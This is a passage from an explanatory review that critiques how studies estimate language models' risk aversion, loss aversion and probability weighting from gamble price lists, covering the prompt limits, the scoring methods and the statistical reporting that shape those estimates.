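| Chinese farmers, average | 0.48 | 0.69 | 3.47 |

An analyst would describe this model as risk averse, loss averse and inclined to overweight small probabilities, much like a person, even though it never compared any gambles. Repeating the task doesn't expose the problem, because a model that names the same row 300 times will produce very precise estimates.

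Harrison and colleagues designed a test for the same tendency in people. They shortened the Holt–Laury list to six rows and made two versions with unevenly spaced chances of the higher prize. The chances were 30%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% in the first version and 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% in the second. A person with a curvature of 0.3 should take A through row 2 of the first version and through row 4 of the second. Someone drawn to the middle would take A through row 3 both times, which would imply a curvature between 0.68 and 0.97 on the first version and between −0.49 and 0.15 on the second.

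The same test would work for lists 1 to 3. An experimenter could remove the first four rows of list 1 and renumber the rest. A model that previously switched after row 7 because of B's prize should now switch after row 3. If it moves to the new middle or still answers 7, its answer depends on the layout. An experimenter could also randomise the row order, but Harrison and colleagues rejected this for people because it makes the task harder and turns a bias towards the middle rows into random error.

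The three lists also lack a simple check for understanding. In the last row of the Holt–Laury list, both options pay their higher prize with certainty, so anyone who takes A chooses $2.00 over $3.85. Harrison and colleagues regard this row as a test of whether the respondent understood the instructions. In lists 1 to 3, A's worst outcome is always better than B's, so a respondent who takes A throughout could be extremely cautious or could have ignored the numbers. Adding a row to list 2 in which B pays 65 or 20 and A pays 20 or 15 would help to tell these cases apart.

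### A switching number that describes people

A model may also name a row because it expects people to name it. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models choices between earlier and later payments and compared their answers with people's. One model gave 5 as its switching number and explained that this was typical of people.

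The model may not have chosen the number for the reason it gave, because a model can produce a plausible reason for an answer it reached in some other way. If the explanation is accurate, the model was predicting how human respondents would answer. A model that answered 5 on each of lists 1 to 3 for this reason would get a σ of 0.2, an α of 0.7 and a λ of about 4.2 under the villagers' payoffs. These numbers would look like a preference for caution and a strong dislike of losses, although the model had only estimated what people commonly answer.

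Consistency checks can't detect this. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* notes that a single utility function may fit all of a model's answers and still assign values that a person would not. The middle-row model's values do match people's, but for the wrong reason. An experimenter could ask the model separately what it would choose and what most people would choose, using fresh conversations and several versions of the payoffs. If the two answers always matched, the list could not distinguish the model's preference from its prediction about people. If they differed, and the model's own choices changed sensibly with the payoffs, the experimenter would have better reason to treat its switching point as a preference.

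## Estimates for GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro

In 2024, Jia and colleagues gave lists 1 to 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They chose models large enough to handle the gambles and trained on natural human language, which they thought might give the models something like a human personality. They ran each model through the lists 300 times, a number they took from the upper end of human experiments on financial decisions.

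Each run was one conversation with three questions. The prompt contained a whole list and instructed the model to choose option A from row 1 to some row x and option B in the remaining rows. The model had to reply with only x, which had to be a number from 1 to 13 on lists 1 and 2 and from 1 to 6 on list 3.

A model that must answer with a single number cannot report switching more than once. The limits on that number also prevent it from staying with one option throughout, which the villagers and farmers could do. The limits simplify the analysis because every permitted reply gives two inequalities, so no interval should need an arbitrary end. But they make the most extreme preferences indistinguishable from slightly milder ones.

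Jia and colleagues introduce their method with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which choices satisfy if they never contradict one another. Their experiment doesn't test the axiom, though, because answers that give one row number per list can't violate it.

They also criticise earlier studies as circular for assuming prospect theory's value function and then describing models in its terms. Their formulas are more flexible, since they reduce to expected utility theory when α and λ are both 1. The models' answers can therefore favour one theory over the other, but can't show that both are wrong, because the method turns practically any permitted set of three answers into a σ, an α and a λ.

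### The averages

| | σ | α | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.31 | 0.76 | 6.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.33 |
| Human sample | 0.48 | 0.69 | 3.47 |

The human sample's row contains the averages of the Chinese cotton farmers, who were not a control group. The choice of benchmark matters most for λ. Gemini's λ of 2.33 is well below the farmers' 3.47, but closer to the Vietnamese average of 2.63 and slightly above Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25.

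The next table shows these differences as choices. It applies the formulas to four hypothetical respondents who have these average parameters and face the models' payoffs, and lists the last price-list row in which each would choose A.

| Respondent with the averages of | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14 (never switches) | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 10 | 7 | 4 |
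| Chinese farmers | 8 | 9 | 4 |

GPT-4 Turbo differs from the others mainly in list 1, where option B offers a 10% chance of a large prize. Claude differs mainly in list 3, where option B can lose more than option A. In list 2, all three models switch earlier than the farmers. Claude's average estimates almost exactly match the midpoints for switching after row 7 in list 1 and after row 6 in list 2, which are σ = 0.305 and α = 0.76.

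### How Jia and colleagues read them

Jia and colleagues state in the abstract that the models generally resemble people in that they are risk averse and loss averse, and tend to overweight small probabilities. The averages support risk aversion and loss aversion for all three models, at least within the formulas, but they support overweighting only for Claude and Gemini. GPT-4 Turbo's α of 1.18 means it underweights small probabilities, the opposite of the usual human finding.

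The discussion of the results misdescribes probability weighting for two of the three models. It wrongly refers to GPT-4 Turbo's α as less than 1, and it attributes probability underweighting to Claude, although Claude has the lowest α of the three and the paper defines α below 1 as overweighting. The later discussion of personas describes GPT-4 Turbo correctly.

This error matters because Jia and colleagues draw practical conclusions from it. They suggest that GPT-4 Turbo's supposedly low α could make its dialogue more creative or unexpected and lead it to write about less common scenarios. In the slides for their conference talk, they instead associate the model's high risk aversion with "conservative, safe responses" and limited novelty. These predictions conflict, and the experiment supports neither, because the models only named rows in tables of gambles and wrote nothing whose originality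 could be assessed.

The slides describe Claude as more tolerant of risk but cautious about losses, and Gemini as balanced and closer to human behaviour. Whether Gemini is closer depends on the parameter. Its σ is within 0.02 of the farmers' average and its λ is the closest of the three models, but Claude's α is closer than Gemini's.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the last row of list 1

GPT-4 Turbo's average parameters, σ = 0.60 and α = 1.18, imply choosing option A in row 14 of list 1, but the prompt required every reply to accept option B in that row. Option B pays $850 with a 10% chance and $2 otherwise, so its expected value is $86.80, compared with $9.50 for A. A respondent with these parameters would still choose A, because the formulas give A a value of 2.31 and B a value of 2.25. B's $850 prize would have to rise to about $977 before she found the two options equally good.

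Averaging over runs can't explain the discrepancy. For each σ there is a highest α at which a respondent still takes B in row 14. This limit falls increasingly fast as σ rises, from about 1.56 at σ = 0.3 to 1.15 at σ = 0.6 and 0.65 at σ = 0.9. Because of this shape, the average of any set of combinations within the limit is also within it, but the combination of σ = 0.60 and α = 1.18 is above it. The method also uses midpoints, which lie well inside the limit, so even 300 answers of 13 with an average σ of 0.60 would produce an average α of only about 1.09.

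So either GPT-4 Turbo sometimes replied with 14 and those replies stayed in the data, or the calculation was wrong for late switches. One possible error is omitting the inequality for row 14. The inequalities would then set no upper bound on the estimates, which would depend on the wide intervals where Jia and colleagues start their search. The switching rows would show which explanation is correct.

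In either case, the averages point to many answers at or near the end of list 1. Such answers would be very cautious, since a respondent who takes A in row 13 gives up an average of $42.30, more than four times the expected value of A. The number 13 also appears in the prompt's last instruction before the reply, so a model that tended to repeat the limit would appear to underweight small probabilities. Copying does not fully explain the results, because list 2 has the same limit and its averages fit a switch after row 5. Testing a prompt with no limit, or with the limit stated before the list, would show how much the wording contributed.

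### Claude's loss aversion

Claude's average λ of 6.32 depends heavily on how the method scores one answer. Its λ estimates range from 2.97 to 9.16. Recalculating the midpoints from the payoffs gives 2.97 for a switch after row 4 if σ is 0.305. A switch after row 6 gives 9.15 at the same σ and 9.16 at σ = 0.505. All of Claude's answers to list 3 were therefore 4, 5 or 6, and 6 was the highest number it could give.

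The average of 6.32 also gives a rough estimate of how often the model answered 6, the last permitted row. If it never answered 5, about 54% of its answers must have been 6. If it almost never answered 4, the share is about 43%. The model therefore answered 6 in between 128 and 163 of the 300 runs.

Each of these runs has a λ of about 9.15 in the data, but the answer only places λ between 4.8 and 13.5. The average changes a great deal with the position of the true values in that interval:

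| Value assigned to an answer of 6 | Claude's average λ |
|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval, 4.8 | 4.0 to 4.5 |
| Midpoint with the farmers' row 7, 7.0 | 5.1 to 5.4 |
| Midpoint that the study used, 9.15 | 6.32 |
| Upper end of the interval, 13.5 | 8.2 to 8.7 |

The right-hand column gives ranges because it is uncertain how many of the other answers were 4s and how many were 5s. At the lower end of the interval, Claude would be only a little more loss averse than the average farmer. But the farmers could take A in all seven rows, whereas Claude could not give a row number above 6. Even 13.5 would be too low for any run in which Claude would have taken A throughout.

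The ranking of the models doesn't depend on the scoring. Claude chose A in row 4 in all 300 of its runs, preferring an even chance of winning $0.50 or losing $2 to an even chance of winning $15 or losing $8. It gave up $4.25 in expected value to avoid the larger loss. At σ = 0.305, this choice requires a λ of at least 2.27. GPT-4 Turbo's average λ of 1.48 implies that it mostly switched earlier. Reporting the share of runs that stopped at each row would have preserved this contrast without assigning a precise number to an answer that doesn't determine one.

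### Whether the models saw any losses

According to the prompt for list 3, the models started with $10. A respondent who adds this money to every outcome sees no losses, so her answers depend only on σ and α. The three models' averages offer a check on whether they did this.

| | Last row with A if the $10 is added and λ plays no part | λ the analyst would report | Reported average λ |
|---|---|---|---|
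| GPT-4 Turbo | 3 | 2.0 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 | 2.0 | 6.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 3 | 2.0 | 2.33 |

The explanation does not account for Claude's choices. Claude's curvature and probability weighting would lead it to switch after row 3, but it never switched before row 4, so something else made it avoid the larger losses. Loss aversion is the obvious candidate, although general pessimism about gambles could have the same effect. GPT-4 Turbo switched earlier than this reading of the prompt predicts.

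Gemini's average is close enough to 2.0 that ordinary curvature could explain most of its apparent loss aversion. For example, it would average 2.33 if it answered 3 in about 70% of runs and 4 in the rest. The study can't show whether Gemini was loss averse or treated the $10 as part of its winnings, so the claim that all three models are loss averse is best supported for Claude.

### An impossible standard deviation

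For Claude's α, Jia and colleagues give a minimum of 0.555, a maximum of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.2557. These figures are incompatible, because the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, cannot exceed half the distance between the minimum and maximum, here 0.1275. With an average of 0.76, which is close to the maximum, it cannot exceed about 0.10.

The revised version of the paper from November 2024 still contains the figure. A decimal point may be misplaced, since 0.0256 would fit the other numbers. The error doesn't affect the average of 0.76, but one standard deviation either side of it would run from 0.50 to 1.02. That range includes α = 1, so Claude might appear not to distort probabilities in a substantial share of its runs. If the minimum and maximum are right, α was below 1 in every run.

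### Personas

In a second experiment, Jia and colleagues preceded each question with a description of a person. The basic version gave an age, sex, level of education, marital status and place of residence. A longer version added sexual orientation, disability, race, religion and political affiliation. The table compares the averages without a persona with the estimates for one basic persona, an urban man between 25 and 55 who has never married and whose education falls between high school and a bachelor's degree. (He is the reference case in the regressions, which estimate the effect of changing each feature.)

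| | σ without and with the persona | α without and with | λ without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60, 0.28 | 1.18, 0.85 | 1.48, 1.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.31, 0.38 | 0.76, 0.69 | 6.32, 2.45 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50, 0.76 | 0.88, 1.24 | 2.33, 2.78 |

GPT-4 Turbo became less risk averse and went from underweighting small probabilities to overweighting them, while its loss aversion stayed the same. Claude's σ and α changed little, but its λ fell by more than half. Gemini became more risk averse, and its probability weighting moved in the opposite direction to GPT-4 Turbo's. Claude's new estimates are close to the Vietnamese averages, but they are just as close to the estimates for a model that always names the middle row.

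These shifts probably came more from the prompt's wording than from the personas it described. The prompt ended by telling the model to "consider the risk preferences and decision-making processes of a person with these characteristics", so the model was predicting someone else's choice, while the first experiment had asked for its own. Two results support this explanation. Jia and colleagues drew the personas once at random and once in proportions that matched real populations, and found no significant difference between the averages. GPT-4 Turbo's σ also fell by 0.32 when a persona was present, whereas no basic feature changed it by more than 0.04.

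Gemini's figures also show the problem with the last row of list 1, but the discrepancy is much larger. Someone with σ = 0.76 and α = 1.24 would refuse B until its prize exceeded $8,000, while every permitted reply accepted B at $850. A small rounding error couldn't produce a gap this large. Gemini's persona estimates for σ and α are therefore unreliable as measurements, even if they correctly indicate that its answers moved towards A.

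### Which features made a difference

The basic regressions estimate 81 effects, one for each combination of nine features, three parameters and three models. Twelve are significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about four. Nine of the 12 are for Claude, two are for Gemini and one is for GPT-4 Turbo. The counts for Gemini and GPT-4 Turbo are about what one would expect if the descriptions made no difference to either model.

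Most of the persona effects on Claude are small. A rural persona lowered its α by 0.025 and a persona over 55 lowered it by 0.050. A one-row shift on either of the first two lists changes α by about 0.05, so these effects amount to about half a row and one row. In Jia and colleagues' table, marriage significantly affects σ (−0.023) but not α, although they write that Claude may associate being married with overweighting small probabilities.

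With the longer descriptions, Claude became more cautious when it answered for a member of a sexual minority, which is the result the paper emphasises most. Compared with a heterosexual persona, σ rose by 0.044 for a homosexual persona, 0.049 for a bisexual one and 0.057 for an asexual one. These effects are three to four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but each again amounts to only about one row on one list.

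Several other findings from the longer descriptions are weaker than the paper indicates. A note under the table defines one star as significance at the 5% level, which requires an effect of roughly twice its standard error. Yet many effects with one star fall short of that:

| Model and persona | Parameter | Effect | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, physically disabled | α | −0.035 | 0.020 | 1.8 |
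| GPT-4 Turbo, Obama supporter | λ | −0.104 | 0.061 | 1.7 |
| Claude, African | λ | −0.210 | 0.110 | 1.9 |
| Claude, Asian | λ | −0.206 | 0.120 | 1.7 |
| Claude, Hispanic | λ | −0.225 | 0.117 | 1.9 |

One star in this table seems to mean significance at the 10% level, which is looser than the 5% standard. At the 5% level, GPT-4 Turbo doesn't respond significantly to any of the added features, including the political ones that Jia and colleagues highlight. If none of the 117 effects in the table were real, about 12 would still reach the 10% level by chance.

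The paper notes that human studies may find no differences in risk preference between sexual minorities and other people, and offers two explanations for the mismatch with the models' answers: the human studies may be flawed, or the models may have a mistaken picture of these groups. It also asks whether better models could one day supplement the evidence in social science. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it shows what Claude predicts about an asexual person, and a stereotype would produce the same answers as real knowledge.

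The concern for users is more plausible. If a chatbot recommends a more cautious investment because a customer is gay, that stereotype could cost the customer money. But Jia and colleagues did not test advice, and the persona prompt explicitly asked the model to take the description into account. A direct test would mention the customer's characteristics in passing and then ask for a recommendation.

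Nor did the descriptions make the runs as varied as a human sample. If each persona experiment again had 300 runs, the standard errors for the female persona imply the following spread in the answers, measured as a standard deviation:

| | σ | α | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.35 |
| Chinese farmers | 0.33 | 0.23 | 3.92 |

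The farmers varied more than the personas on every parameter, even though they all grew cotton in four provinces and were mostly men of around 50, while the personas covered both sexes, all adult ages and every level of education. Some of the farmers' variation is surely noise, and their λ could take more extreme values, but a researcher who used these models in place of a population would underestimate how much people differ.

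### Later models

The three models were current in 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, used in the experiments on question format, belong to much later generations. The other study that gave models all three lists, by Wang, Lin and colleagues, used seven other models and asked about each row separately, so it does not replicate this one.

The old estimates may also not carry over to newer models. All three models answered with a number and no reasoning, whereas many newer models reason before they reply. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) contrasts the risky choices of reasoning models with those of conversational ones. If a similar contrast appears on price lists, a successor's σ, α and λ could differ from those of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus even with an identical prompt. Repeating the study would be easy because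 Jia and colleagues published the full prompt and all 35 rows. The repeat would be more informative if researchers also published the switching rows, removed the limits on the answers and restored the farmers' original payoffs.

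## Estimates from repeated choices in each row

The other study that gave models all three lists asked for a separate choice in each row. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and five smaller models whose weights anyone can download. They recorded how often each model took the safer option in each row. Because this gave them 35 choice shares to fit with only three parameters, they could check whether prospect theory describes the choices, which the interval-midpoint method does not allow.

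The paper appeared in August 2025 as *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs* and kept that title in a February 2026 revision. The current version has a milder title, *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, and concludes that the theory is "not consistently reliable across models".

### From a choice share to three parameters

In row 7 of list 1, option A offers a 30% chance of $40 and otherwise $10, and option B offers a 10% chance of $150 and otherwise $5. The researchers sampled each model's choice 256 times and calculated the share of A choices. They then needed a formula for the share that prospect theory predicts.

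They value gains and losses with the same power function as Jia and colleagues, but they weight probabilities with an older formula by Tversky and Kahneman:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ).

At γ = 1 the weights equal the probabilities. Moderately lower values overweight small chances and underweight large ones.

For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the researchers estimate γ = 0.814 and value a gain x at x^0.495. With these numbers, A is worth 4.13 and B is worth 3.59. The difference, D = 0.54, goes into a choice rule with the same form as the temperature formula at τ = 1:

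P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)).

The rule predicts that the model takes A in 63% of samples.

Suppose the model had actually taken A in 192 of the 256 samples, or 75%. The logarithm of the probability of such a record, given the prediction, is

192 × ln 0.63 + 64 × ln 0.37 = −152.

Maximum-likelihood estimation means adding up this figure for all 35 rows and searching for the values of the curvature, γ and λ that give the highest total. λ affects only the seven rows of list 3.

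The researchers used a bootstrap to compute confidence intervals. They generated artificial answers from the fitted probabilities, choosing A with a probability of 63% in this row, and estimated the parameters again from those answers. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval.

The mean absolute error measures fit as the average gap between predicted and actual shares, which is 12 percentage points in this example. McFadden's pseudo-R² measures fit by comparing the log-likelihood with that of pure guessing. Guessing gives a log-likelihood of 256 × ln 0.5 = −177, so the pseudo-R² for this row alone would be 1 − 152/177 = 0.14.

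### What the fits found

Wang and colleagues use σ for the exponent itself, so a σ of 0.495 in their paper is a curvature of 0.505. The table gives the converted figures. The number in each open model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Curvature σ | λ | γ | Mean error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.553 | 4.000 | 2.888 | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.505 | 1.499 | 0.814 | 0.134 | 0.225 |
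| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.402 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.497 | 1.909 | 0.896 | 0.257 | 0.067 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.571 | 0.010 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.155 | 0.132 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.415 | 0.010 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 |

The researchers conclude that the models have human-like risk preferences and probability weighting, but weaker and less consistent loss aversion than people. The curvature estimates are indeed similar across models, but the estimates in the other two columns vary much more. Two of the seven values of γ are far above 1, whereas the usual human value is below 1.

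Gemini's estimates describe a plausible respondent who is risk averse and somewhat loss averse, and who moderately overweights small probabilities. If this respondent made no random errors, she would choose A for the last time in row 9 of list 1, row 7 of list 2 and row 2 of list 3.

GPT-5-Mini's estimates describe someone far more cautious, who never switches to B on list 1 and switches only around row 13 on list 2. They also imply that the size of B's prize hardly affects the model's choices on list 1, with A predicted in 70% of samples when the prize is $68 and 69% when it is $1,700. The actual shares may have varied more, since the predictions miss by 11.5 points on average, but the fitted parameters can't represent that variation.

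Newer models may not be as risk-averse. Mikaelson and colleagues found that every size of GPT-5.6 was within half a unit of risk neutrality on the 50:50 gamble for 20 units. Their instructions did not ban expected-value calculations, which may partly explain the difference.

### The fit thresholds

Wang and colleagues call a fit unreliable if the mean error is above 0.20, and say that prospect theory lacks explanatory power if the pseudo-R² is below 0.10. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B fail both tests. For Llama, the predicted share of A is off by 33 percentage points on average, so its σ of 0.415 describes its choices poorly.

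The failure of Qwen2.5-14B fits poorly with the paper's practical advice. The researchers recommend models with at least 14 billion parameters for systems that rely on prospect theory, because they found that larger models follow it more closely. But Qwen2.5-14B is the only model of exactly that size in the study, and the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family passed.

The pseudo-R² also depends on how consistently the model chooses the same option within a row. If a model chose between A and B in a 70:30 ratio in every row, a formula that predicted every share exactly would score only 0.12. With a 95:5 ratio, an exact prediction would score 0.71. Qwen2.5-7B has the smallest mean error of the seven models, under 5 points, but its pseudo-R² is barely above the threshold. Its choices must therefore have been fairly close to even splits in many rows. The formulas reproduce those splits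 well, but the small error doesn't show that the model has a clear preference.

Other choice data have produced much higher scores. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fits several versions of prospect theory to nine models and reports pseudo-R² values of up to 0.81. Decisive choices may explain part of the gap, since five of the nine models took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value. The tasks and models also differed, so the gap alone does not show that prospect theory describes one group of models better.

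A narrow confidence interval does not mean the formulas fit well. For Llama, the 95% interval for curvature runs only from 0.408 to 0.422, even though the formulas fail to predict its choices. The bootstrap generates artificial answers from the fitted formulas, so it measures how much the estimates would vary if those formulas were correct. It also treats answers from the same conversation as independent.

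### One exponent for curvature and decisiveness

A more basic problem is that the choice rule converts a difference in value directly into a probability, with no parameter for how decisively the model chooses. The exponent therefore has to account for both the curvature of the value function and the decisiveness of the choices.

Under the power formula, multiplying every payoff by ten would not change the switching rows. But with Gemini's exponent, it multiplies D by 10^0.495 = 3.13, so the choice rule predicts much more consistent answers when a row is repeated.

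Row 7 of list 3 shows the effect on the estimate. Option A is a gain of $1 or a loss of $8, and option B is a gain of $30 or a loss of $11. With the estimates for Gemini, B is worth 1.78 more than A, and the rule predicts that Gemini chooses A in 14% of samples. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, the prediction would fall to 0.4%. If a model still chose A in 14% of samples, its preferences and amount of randomness would be the same as before, but the rule would need a different exponent to match its answers in this row.

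The sampling temperature has a similar effect. If the answer is a single letter, halving the temperature would lower the share of A in row 7 from 14% to 3% without changing the model's scores for the letters.

| Experiment | Share of A in row 7 | Curvature that fits this share |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 14% | 0.505 |
| All payoffs ten times larger, same choices | 14% | 0.672 |
| Original payoffs, half the temperature | 3% | 0.330 |

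These calculations use one row and keep λ and γ at Gemini's values. A fit to all 35 rows would have to compromise between them and would give different numbers. It would still have the same problem, because none of the three parameters can rescale D equally in every row without changing the preferences. The curvature at half the temperature happens to equal the human benchmark in the paper, so a model could appear more human in its attitude to risk just because the experimenter changed a sampling setting.

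The rule can't describe a perfect expected-value maximiser either. In row 1 of list 2, B's expected value is only $0.30 higher than A's. A perfect maximiser would still choose B every time, but with σ = 0 and γ = 1 the rule predicts B in 57% of samples.

The usual remedy is to add a separate parameter for decisiveness, as Ge and colleagues do with β when they fit prospect theory to language models. Near β = 0 the model chooses almost at random, and at high β it almost always takes the option with the higher value. If β multiplies D in the choice rule, a tenfold increase in payoffs can lower β from 1 to 0.32 and leave the curvature at 0.505. The rows where the shares cross 50% then determine the preferences, and how quickly the shares change around those rows determines β.

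Adding β has a drawback: Ge and colleagues found that β and λ cannot be separated in gambles that contain only losses. None of the three lists contains such gambles, so this would not prevent its use here. The 35 shares that Wang and colleagues collected should be enough to estimate a fourth parameter, so they could refit the same data without running the models again.

The missing parameter also affects the results from list 3. The weight of a 50% chance cancels out of the switching-row calculation, but in the choice rule it multiplies D, so a smaller weight makes the predicted choices less consistent. The weight is 0.49 with Gemini's γ and 0.21 with GPT-5-Mini's. Inconsistent choices can therefore move the estimate of γ away from 1 even if the model does not distort probabilities.

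### Estimates at the edge of the search

Three of the seven values of λ (0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 4.000 for GPT-5-Mini) look like limits of the computer's search. The paper's appendix supports this with confidence intervals for the five open models, given for probabilities in numbers and in words. Many of these intervals stop at exactly 0.010 or 4.000, and none extends past either value. In one of the later tests, Qwen2.5-7B's intervals for λ and γ both run from 0.010 to 4.000, so the data did not narrow down either parameter within the permitted range.

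An estimate at the limit of the allowed range would probably have fallen beyond it if the range had been wider. GPT-5-Mini's λ is therefore better read as "4 or more", provided the rest of the fit is sound. The appendix contains no intervals for either commercial model, so readers can't use it to judge how precisely the data determine this λ or Gemini's 1.499.

The values at the lower limit are absurd if taken literally. With λ = 0.010 and Llama's curvature, a gain of less than one cent would make up for a loss of $21. A more likely explanation is that the model often chose B on list 3 regardless of the losses. A bias towards the first option, which is B in the prompt template, could produce this pattern. Wang and colleagues describe boundary values as signs of a failed regression, yet Qwen2.5-7B passes their two thresholds with a λ of 0.010. A usable test of fit would also have to reject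 estimates at the limits.

The exponent also reaches its lower limit, and in those cases the choice rule makes indecision look like curvature. In two tests with verbal probabilities, Qwen2.5-7B's exponent was 0.010, a curvature of 0.99. A prize of $1,700 is then worth only 6% more than a prize of $5, which would be extreme risk aversion. But the pseudo-R² was 0.000 in one test and −0.001 in the other, so the formulas predicted the choices no better than a coin toss. The fitting procedure selected an exponent near zero because it best reproduces guessing: it makes all gains almost equally valuable, so the rule predicts a share close to 50% in every row of lists 1 and 2.

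### Comparing the two studies

The two studies define loss aversion in the same way, but their other figures need different kinds of conversion.

| | Jia and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | How to compare them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a gain x | x^(1−σ) | x^σ | Subtract the second σ from 1 |
| Probability weighting | Prelec's formula, α | Tversky and Kahneman's formula, γ | Compare the weights, not α and γ |
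| Loss aversion | λ | λ | No conversion |
| Source of the estimate | Average of 300 interval midpoints | One fit to all choices | Calculate the switching rows |

Converting the exponent reverses the direction of every comparison. When Wang and colleagues write that the models' σ is slightly lower than the human value, they mean that the models' value functions are more curved.

No single formula converts γ to α, but the two weighting functions nearly coincide over part of the range. The table compares their weights for the probabilities in the three lists.

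| Chance | Prelec, α = 0.8 | Tversky–Kahneman, γ = 0.814 (Gemini) | Prelec, α = 2.888 | Tversky–Kahneman, γ = 2.888 (GPT-5-Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.142 | 0.141 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| 30% | 0.313 | 0.325 | 0.181 | 0.043 |
| 50% | 0.474 | 0.485 | 0.707 | 0.213 |
| 70% | 0.645 | 0.648 | 0.950 | 0.496 |
| 90% | 0.848 | 0.843 | 0.998 | 0.819 |

For Gemini, an α of 0.8 gives almost the same weights as the published γ. Gemini's estimates imply switching at rows 9 and 7. As a check, applying the lookup formulas for the villagers' lists to these rows gives σ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, so the conversion works well in this case. Jia and colleagues found similar values, 0.50 and 0.88, for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, but the formats differ, so this is weak evidence of continuity between the models.

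GPT-5-Mini's γ of 2.888 has no equivalent in Prelec's formula, where an α of 2.888 would mean underweighting small chances and strongly overweighting large ones. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, this value puts every weight in the table below the true probability, so the estimates describe general pessimism about winning rather than a reversal of the usual distortion. On list 3, this formula also gives a weight of only 0.213 to a 50% chance of losing, which is hard to reconcile with pessimism. A fit with separate weights for gains and losses could avoid this contradiction.

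The paper's human benchmark attributes an exponent of 0.670, a λ of 2.630 and a γ of 0.685 to the Vietnamese study, but only λ matches that study's averages. The exponents there were 0.59 and 0.63 in the two regions, and the α of 0.74 corresponds to a γ of roughly 0.77. In the formula that Wang and colleagues use, a γ of 0.685 gives a 90% chance a weight of 0.77, whereas the villagers' α of 0.74 gives it a weight of 0.83. Even with corrected numbers, the comparison would remain doubtful, because the human estimates come from the rows where people switched and do not depend on how decisively they chose.

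### Probabilities in words

In the second half of the study, Wang and colleagues replaced percentages with expressions such as "likely". They first found the percentage that each model treated as equal to each of 14 expressions. "Likely" meant 65% for Qwen2.5-32B, 50% for GPT-5-Mini and 5% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 80% for people in an earlier study. They then gave the five open models the three lists again in four versions, with words in the safer option, the riskier option or both. Curvature changed little in most models, but λ and γ often changed a lot. Mistral-7B's λ was 0.57 with percentages and 0.01, 0.01, 2.26 and 0.27 with words. The fit did not always get worse, and the pseudo-R² of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that had failed, rose to about 0.34 when both options used words. The researchers interpret the changes in the parameters as evidence that the models'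 risk preferences are unstable, but some of the changes may come from how the researchers matched words to numbers. For Llama, they used "almost certain" for both the 70% and the 90% chance and then rescaled each pair of probabilities to add up to 100%. The same two words therefore counted as 68% in one gamble and 74% in another, so the estimates depend on a difference that was not in the wording of that outcome.

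## What lists of sure amounts and other tasks have found

Lists 1 to 3 produce only three switching rows per run, so a shift of one row can change an estimate noticeably. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study used a slower method that yields far more data. The experimenter repeats the list of sure sums for dozens of gambles to get a certainty equivalent for each, then uses a curve-fitting program to fit one set of parameters to all of them. In studies that used this method or a variant of it, language models usually look closer to risk-neutral than they do on lists 1 to 3.

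### What each kind of gamble reveals

If a gamble pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, its certainty equivalent C satisfies

C/x = w(p)^(1/(1−σ)).

The experimenter varies p to find out how the respondent weights probabilities. With Prelec's formula for w, the equation becomes

ln(−ln(C/x)) = α × ln(−ln p) − ln(1−σ).

The answers should therefore lie on a straight line when the left side is plotted against ln(−ln p). The line's slope is α, and its height at ln(−ln p) = 0, where p is about 37%, gives σ.

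This way of separating σ from α depends on Prelec's formula. Varying the stakes makes the separation possible without it, because two gambles with the same probability share the same decision weight. For example, Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students gave a median certainty equivalent of $36 for an even chance of $100 or nothing, and $141 for an even chance of $200 or $100. These answers give two equations:

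w(0.5) = (36/100)^(1−σ),

w(0.5) = (141^(1−σ) − 100^(1−σ)) / (200^(1−σ) − 100^(1−σ)).

The solution is σ = 0.16 and w(0.5) = 0.42, close to the 0.12 and 0.42 that Tversky and Kahneman obtained from all their data. The second gamble helps because its lower prize is $100 instead of $0. Doubling both prizes of the first gamble would add no information about σ, since under the power formula the certainty equivalent would double too.

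Measuring loss aversion requires gambles that mix gains and losses, because when all outcomes are losses, λ multiplies both the sure loss and the risky one and cancels out.

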